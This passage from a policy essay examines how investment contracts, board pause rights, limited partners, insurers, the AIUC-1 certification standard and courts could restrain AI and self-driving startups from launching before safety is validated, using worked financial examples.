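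The two sides must also agree on who decides whether the company has reached the milestone. One older model contract, UTEN Portugal's *Stock Purchase Agreement*, leaves this to either the board or the investors. Investors prefer to decide themselves, but founders fear that an investor who has lost interest will refuse to pay. Mondaq's *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings* says NVCA now suggests certification by the board or a third party. SoftBank's contract left the decision to Cruise.

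### A better clause

A startup with six months of cash left might have signed a clause like this:

> The Investor will pay $15 million when the Company first operates its product commercially without a human supervisor.

A better version would pay for the evidence instead:

> The Investor will pay $15 million when the Reviewer accepts the Company's safety case for operating without a human supervisor in the stated conditions. The Company does not have to begin operating this way to receive the money. The Company and the Investor will name the Reviewer when they sign this agreement. The Reviewer will own no shares in either, will receive the same fee whatever the decision, and may see every incident log and test result. If the head of safety documents a reason for delay and the Reviewer confirms it, the Investor will advance $800,000 a month for up to three months and deduct these advances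 from the $15 million. The Company will receive no payment under this agreement while it operates without a supervisor and without the Reviewer's acceptance.

The advances are a form of bridge money. Venture funding already uses bridge money and third-party certification of milestones, but no well-known contract combines them for safety, so the clause as a whole is a proposal.

The earlier launch example can show what the new clause would change. In that example, the stake was $50 million, the accident risk was 10% (or 1% after validation) and the threshold for waiting was 91%. Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of finishing the safety case and getting it accepted within six months, 85% within nine months and 95% within a year. Suppose also that a startup that launches early under the new clause has a 50% chance of finding other money.

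| Contract | Chance of surviving the wait | Value of launching now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on deployment, no bridge | 40% | $45.0 million | $19.8 million |
| Pays on deployment, three-month bridge | 85% | $45.0 million | $42.1 million |
| Pays on an accepted safety case, no bridge | 40% | $22.5 million | $19.8 million |
| Pays on an accepted safety case, three-month bridge | 85% | $22.5 million | $42.1 million |

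The founder waits only in the last case, where the bridge lets the company survive the delay and the new condition removes the reward for launching early. But a company that uses all three advances gets only $12.6 million at the end, which lasts just under 16 months instead of almost 19.

An investor who cares only about returns might still prefer the old clause, because in this example an early launch succeeds 90% of the time, while waiting with a three-month bridge succeeds only 84% of the time. A six-month bridge would raise the success rate for waiting to 94%. The longer bridge would also reduce the investor's average loss from about $0.36 million to about $0.24 million, because fewer companies would fail after spending the advances.

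The new condition also matters less when funding is easy to raise. If a startup that launched early had more than about a 94% chance of raising money elsewhere, its founder would again choose to launch early, even with the three-month bridge.

### How founders could game it

A founder's easiest trick is to look for a friendly reviewer. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a bad safety case, and their mistakes are independent, a founder who can try three has a 49% chance of getting it through. The clause names the reviewer at the start to prevent this. But a reviewer who wants more work from startups may still be lenient, and one whom the investor recommended may favour the investor.

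A founder could ask for approval under very easy conditions, such as driving on one quiet road in dry weather, and then use that approval to impress the next investor. The contract should therefore describe the intended use in detail and specify which later changes to the product require a new review, since an AI agent startup could replace its model the day after the reviewer approves the old one.

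Bridge money might also tempt a founder whose product is late because of poor sales or bad planning to call it a safety delay and get three more months of funding. The reviewer has to confirm the reason, but any product has some unfinished test that could serve as an excuse. This abuse would be limited because the advances come out of the company's own later payment, and it seems much less harmful than an unsafe launch.

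Under the clause, the company still needs the money, so the founder could rush the safety case instead of other work. This is dangerous if the reviewer can't tell a rushed safety case from a careful one.

### Who can say no after the deal

After they invest, investors mostly act through the board. The directors they appoint see little of the daily work, so the board depends on someone inside the company to report problems. That person could be a head of safety who reports directly to the board and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss without its consent. At Uber's self-driving unit, a manager's warning reached senior executives only a few days before the fatal crash.

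In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that boards specify who can pause a release, what evidence triggers the pause and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. This costs almost nothing, so even a startup with three directors could do it.

Large AI developers have more complex arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five members with no financial stake in the company. The trust appoints and can remove four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through their 50.1% of the shareholder vote, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House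 official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The Trust's majority is less secure than it looks. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide. Another of the four seats fell vacant in May and was still empty in late October, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the company's pre-listing rules, the chief executive could break a tie (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

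According to Sharma, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, not the Trust, normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The company needs both the board and the Trust to approve its risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much of the risk.

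OpenAI has given a safety committee the more direct power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Its power is in an agreement with California's attorney general, so the best published example of a right to stop a release came from a public official, not an investor. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

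Neither Anthropic's Trust nor OpenAI's committee is publicly known to have stopped a release against management's wishes. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust and not over safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how a safety dispute would end. But it does show that investors and staff can undo a decision that a board had the legal right to make.

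### What directors may put ahead of profit

A director who votes for a delay also has to consider shareholders' interests. In an ordinary company, the delay is rarely hard to justify if an accident could ruin the business, because shareholders would lose too. It is harder to justify when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as in the launch example.

A public benefit corporation gives directors more discretion because Delaware law requires its board to balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders left them little choice but to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a benefit corporation could have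 weighed other considerations.

A board can be allowed to consider the public's interests without being required to protect them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Outsiders have little power to object. Sharma explains that a shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year to enforce the terms of Anthropic's Trust. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, that stake might cost about $150 billion.

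An investor in a small startup could negotiate much stronger rights than that, and changing the charter is cheap. An unusual structure doesn't necessarily put investors off, either. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars with its Trust in place, though a company growing that fast can set terms that an ordinary startup cannot.

### Setting money aside for a delay

A right to pause a launch is of little use if the company can't afford the delay. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. If a startup spends a net $0.8 million a month, a three-month delay costs it $2.4 million plus any lost sales.

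The board could lock that sum in a separate account, but if it comes out of the startup's existing $12 million, the cash for normal operations lasts 12 months instead of 15. A founder who needs six months to raise money would have to start in month six instead of month nine, with three months less to produce the evidence, so the reserve would create some of the pressure it was meant to relieve. It would be better for the investor to hold the $2.4 million and promise it in the contract, provided that the fund keeps the money available.

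## Checks on the investors: fund backers, insurers, standards and courts

A venture fund that reserves $2.4 million in case a startup needs to delay for safety can't invest that money elsewhere in the meantime. If the startup never needs it, the fund has given up some profit, and few people will know that it was careful. Most funds will probably need pressure to do this, either from their own backers or from someone who can make them pay for accidents.

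### Limited partners

Limited partners have the most direct influence over a venture firm because it must return to them every few years to raise its next fund. Before committing money, a limited partner such as a pension fund can ask for a condition in the partnership agreement or in a side letter, a separate contract between the venture fund and one investor. The firm might promise, for example, to report serious accidents at its companies or never to make a tranche of funding conditional on removing a human supervisor. Once limited partners have committed their money, they have little influence until the next fund, since they leave investment decisions to the firm.

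The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, offers a questionnaire for these negotiations, the *Venture Capital Responsible Investment DDQ* (2022). A limited partner can use it to request a firm's policies on whistleblowing and on what it refuses to fund, and to ask about commitments in its fund agreements and side letters.

The PRI's newer advice on AI is more general. Abrams, who heads its work on human rights and governance, suggests eight first steps, such as finding out which AI systems a company uses and who on its board oversees them. None of the eight concerns funding deadlines. Abrams also points to investors with their own AI expectations, including Railpen, which runs British railway workers' pensions, and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank has written to more than 60 company boards about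 responsible AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024). It can back up its letters with shareholder votes, but a pension fund that invests through a venture fund has no vote at the startup.

Many limited partners seem worried about AI. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports a survey in which three quarters of limited partners considered harm from data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. According to ImpactAlpha, about half of the venture professionals surveyed by Reframe Venture expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. American limited partners have started asking directly about AI risk, while in Europe the pressure was already high and has not risen much. However, there is no public example of a startup delaying a launch because a limited partner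 insisted.

Limited partners have a reason to keep quiet, since the best venture funds can choose their investors. Pandian and Dunbar, writing for the PRI in 2022, describe a fear of being shut out of top funds and note that almost none of the best-known venture firms had signed up to the PRI.

Limited partners also profit from the risks. In the earlier example of a 20-company fund, the bold strategy would bring them about $113 million more than the cautious one, after the managers' share of the profit. It would leave them worse off only if they bore more than 31% of the extra $360 million in harm to outsiders. Even a huge pension fund bears only a tiny part of the harm from a given accident, so a pension fund that objects will mostly do so on principle or because it fears a scandal.

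### The 2023 pledge and the 2024 playbook

Venture firms have also made promises. In October 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit whose founder also ran the venture firm General Catalyst, was preparing a pledge with the US Commerce Department. The plan then was for signatories to disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits, according to Fortune (2023).

The version published that November was softer. Signatories promised to set up internal governance for AI, be appropriately transparent, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products for safety, and keep improving them. Enforcement was up to each firm and its investors, according to Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*. More than 40 venture firms initially signed, including SoftBank Investment Advisers, which manages the fund that invested in Cruise. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree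 on AI's future* (2023) reports that Marc Andreessen, whose firm backed Zenefits and Synapse, replied "Absolutely not" on social media.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted over 100 signatories a few months later and thought the pledge could reshape due diligence, with investors asking startups for risk forecasts and detailed testing plans. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Fewer than half of the firms in the Reframe survey include responsible AI in their due diligence, according to UK Private Capital (2026). The survey didn't separate signatories from other firms, and signatories may be more likely to include it. But investors who answer a survey about responsible AI are presumably more interested in it than most, so the figure for the whole industry could be lower.

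Nobody appears to have published a check on whether signatories kept their commitments. Responsible Innovation Labs moved on to elections and other subjects in its newsletter, and the latest listed post is from June, apparently 2025.

The World Economic Forum's playbook, written with the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments, is guidance and has no signatories. It includes questions large investors can ask the firms that manage their money, such as how a firm checks that the companies it invests in follow responsible AI practices.

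Its most useful example for startups is Radical Ventures, a venture firm specialising in AI. In its term sheets, Radical asks founders to commit to working with it on responsible AI guidelines. It also scores each danger by its likelihood and the size of its consequences. In the earlier launch example, this scoring would make the investor consider the harm to outsiders, but a clause about guidelines wouldn't stop the launch.

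The playbook also gives some evidence that investor pressure can change what companies publish. A group of investors campaigned for technology companies to adopt ethical AI policies, and 19 of the 200 companies in a 2023 benchmark later announced their first AI principles. The investors had contacted all 19, but the campaign's effect is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other 181 they also contacted. Publishing principles is also much easier than paying for a safety driver.

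### How an insurer prices an AI agent

Insurers have a stronger reason than investors to care about harm to strangers, because they pay for it. In simplified form, an insurer charges

$$\text{premium} = \frac{pL}{1-e}$$

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *L* the amount the insurer would pay, and *e* the share of the premium that covers its own costs and profit. Suppose *e* is one third. The table applies this to the launch example, in which validation cuts the chance of a $200 million accident from 10% to 1%.

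| Cover | Premium if the startup launches now | Premium after validation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.5 million | $0.15 million |
| $200 million | $30 million | $3 million |

With $10 million of cover, validating the product before launch saves $1.35 million, just over half the cost of a three-month delay at $0.8 million a month. Requiring full cover would have a much bigger effect, because a startup with $4.8 million in cash can't pay a $30 million premium and so could not launch until it had validated the product.

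A founder has little reason to voluntarily buy insurance that mostly protects other people. Insurance is therefore likely to restrain a startup that is running out of money only if a customer, investor or regulator requires it. The insurer also has to know whether the startup did the validation. If it charges every startup the same price, a careful one gets no discount.

Prices for insuring AI agents are hard to find, and insurers have few past claims to base them on. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that arranges this insurance, suggested ways to measure exposure in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The measures include the largest payment an agent can make, how quickly it can make payments, and how long people would need to notice and reverse a mistake. That time would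 be longer at a startup that dropped human approval. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that insurers may price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective. If they do, removing approval would raise a startup's costs immediately, instead of only after an accident.

### Insurers that exclude AI

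Many insurers would prefer to avoid AI risks. Most of their exposure to AI agents is still in policies not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited by Recamara (2026) in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*. Rosanes (2026) warned in July, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, that disputes over what those policies cover may already be forming. Standard AI exclusions written by the American insurance organisation ISO have since been spreading. In November the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses, covering agent losses that ordinary liability and cyber policies leave out, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

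One likely reason for insurers' caution is that so many startups rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 startups for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If one faulty model update would trigger every claim at once, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. At the prices above, it collects $15 million a year, so it would need about 67 years of premiums to cover that one payout. For much the same reason, AIUC's submission recommends tracking how many institutions depend on a common model.

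Exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A company with plenty of money has to pay for its own accidents and may take more care. At a startup with almost none, an exclusion mainly means that victims get less compensation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market. Slower adoption would be a loss if the agents are safe, but some delay may be worthwhile if insurers can't tell which agents are safe.

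### The AIUC-1 standard

A certificate could help insurers judge how safe a startup's AI agents are. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents. An outside auditor reviews the evidence once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 from backers including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), and has since raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

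AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The company would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its payments have limits and that the system records its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent act outside those limits. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which is optional, so a startup could apparently hold the certificate without anyone approving its agent's payments. That may be reasonable for small refunds, but it leaves the startup to decide whether to require human approval, which is the decision that funding pressure is most likely to affect.

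Zeltser identifies other weaknesses in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so a company seeking certification decides which of its products to put forward. The company also picks its own auditor, who will want to be hired again. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC is also a venture-backed startup, and refusing certificates would slow its growth.

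AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified dangerous agents. This argument holds to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. When the voice AI company ElevenLabs was certified and insured, AIUC's chief executive said that "leading insurers" had confidence in the approach, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test, and the insurers have more reason to check its work.

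ElevenLabs announced its certificate after a $500 million funding round. Certification may have helped it sell to large customers, but there is no sign that it was a condition of the investment.

### The allegations against Delve

Startups already need other certificates to win large customers. The best known is SOC 2, an independent auditor's report on how a company protects data. A founder who needs a big contract before the next funding round wants that report quickly, and Delve, a venture-backed startup founded in 2023, sells software to speed up the process.

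In *Delve*, published in March 2026, an anonymous author called DeepDelver accused the company of the same name of producing fake compliance. The central allegation is that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms approved them without real checks. DeepDelver relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet said to link to hundreds of draft reports. Delve's co-founder Karun Kaushik denied the allegations, and the company later wrote, "We have never signed an audit report," according to press coverage reposted by Infinity Compliance. Delve said independent auditors review the evidence and make the final decision.

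That reply deals with who signed the reports, but it doesn't show how carefully the auditors worked, which is the main point in dispute. Infinity Compliance also reports that Delve parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. This shows that the affair damaged Delve, but not that the allegations are true.

If the allegations against Delve are true, some of its customers may have believed they had passed a real audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face legal consequences themselves. An investor who accepts a certificate during due diligence could reduce this risk by calling the auditor and asking which tests it ran and what failed.

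### When courts can reach an investor

Someone injured by a startup's product can sue the startup but can rarely collect from its investors, because limited liability protects a venture fund like any other shareholder. American courts set this protection aside mainly when an owner dominates a company and abuses it, for example by draining its cash so that it can't pay its debts. A fund with a fifth of the shares and one board seat hardly ever fits that description.

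Investors can still be liable for what they do themselves. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over cleanup costs at a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent company does not have to pay merely because it controls a subsidiary, but may have to if it runs the plant itself. The Court also noted that judges generally presume that people who serve both companies are acting for the subsidiary when they do its business. Similar reasoning would probably protect a fund whose partner, as a startup's director, votes for an early launch.

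The director is more exposed to liability than the fund. A director who personally orders a harmful act, such as switching off a safeguard knowing that people will get hurt, can be liable to the victims. Urging the company to grow faster would not normally make a director liable, and a victim would struggle to prove what a director said in private.

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company's main risks. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders have to show bad faith to win such a case, and any damages normally go to the company, not to the people it hurt. But directors can easily reduce the risk of such a suit by making sure the board gets regular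 safety reports, so the duty may do some good even though few shareholders win.

Lawsuits against venture firms are otherwise fairly common. Abe Cable and Emily Strauss found that about 25% of active firms were involved in at least one between 2014 and 2025 (described in Epstein, 2026, *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*). That is about 2.4% a year if the risk was the same every year. Plaintiffs often sue the investors because the startup has no money left. By the end of the period, nearly 40% of the lawsuits alleged a breach of a duty of loyalty or care to the company or its shareholders, as in the Good Technology case, and such claims do little for injured third parties.

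Making investors liable whenever they influence a safety decision could backfire. A fund with a veto over removing human supervisors would face more legal risk than one that never asked about safety, so lawyers would advise funds not to ask. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a rule that avoids this problem by making all shareholders pay the company's unpaid debts to accident victims in proportion to their ownership. A fund with 20% of a startup could owe up to $40 million after a $200 million accident, eight times what the fund in the earlier example invested in each company. This would give the fund a strong reason to care about validation, but the fund might also stop backing useful products that carry some unavoidable risk.

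For now, courts are more likely to put pressure on the startup itself. Abrams cites a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In May 2025, an American court allowed a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination to go ahead. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated, but it indicated that the supplier of an AI tool may be directly liable, as well as the employer using it. If suppliers are liable, investors in hiring agents would have to allow for that cost when they value a startup.

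### What a fraud costs a venture firm

Backing a startup accused of fraud can also hurt a venture firm that never loses in court. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* matched 81 startups that American authorities had accused of fraud with 217 venture firms that backed them, and compared those firms with others in the two years before and after the case became public. The firms that had backed an accused startup made about 8% fewer deals afterwards. They also raised less money from limited partners and took longer to raise it. The paper describes the fall in the amount raised as "three times", which is too vague to give a reliable size.

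The researchers also conclude that these firms tightened their screening and monitoring, but they infer this from which startups the firms backed. The firms chose startups about 3% closer to their offices, and so easier to visit, and backed fewer young companies. Neither change shows that the firms read incident logs or called former employees. A firm that could raise less money might also have become more cautious because it had less to lose. The researchers doubt this explanation because firms with better past results, which should find it easier to raise money, cut back more.

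The results offer some hope that limited partners can discipline a venture firm afterwards, even though accused founders start new companies about as often as others. But the firms in this study had backed companies accused of fraud, which usually harms investors as well. An accident that hurts only outsiders may not reduce a fund's returns. The fatal crash in Tempe happened about a year before Uber went public, and Benchmark still made a huge profit on its shares.
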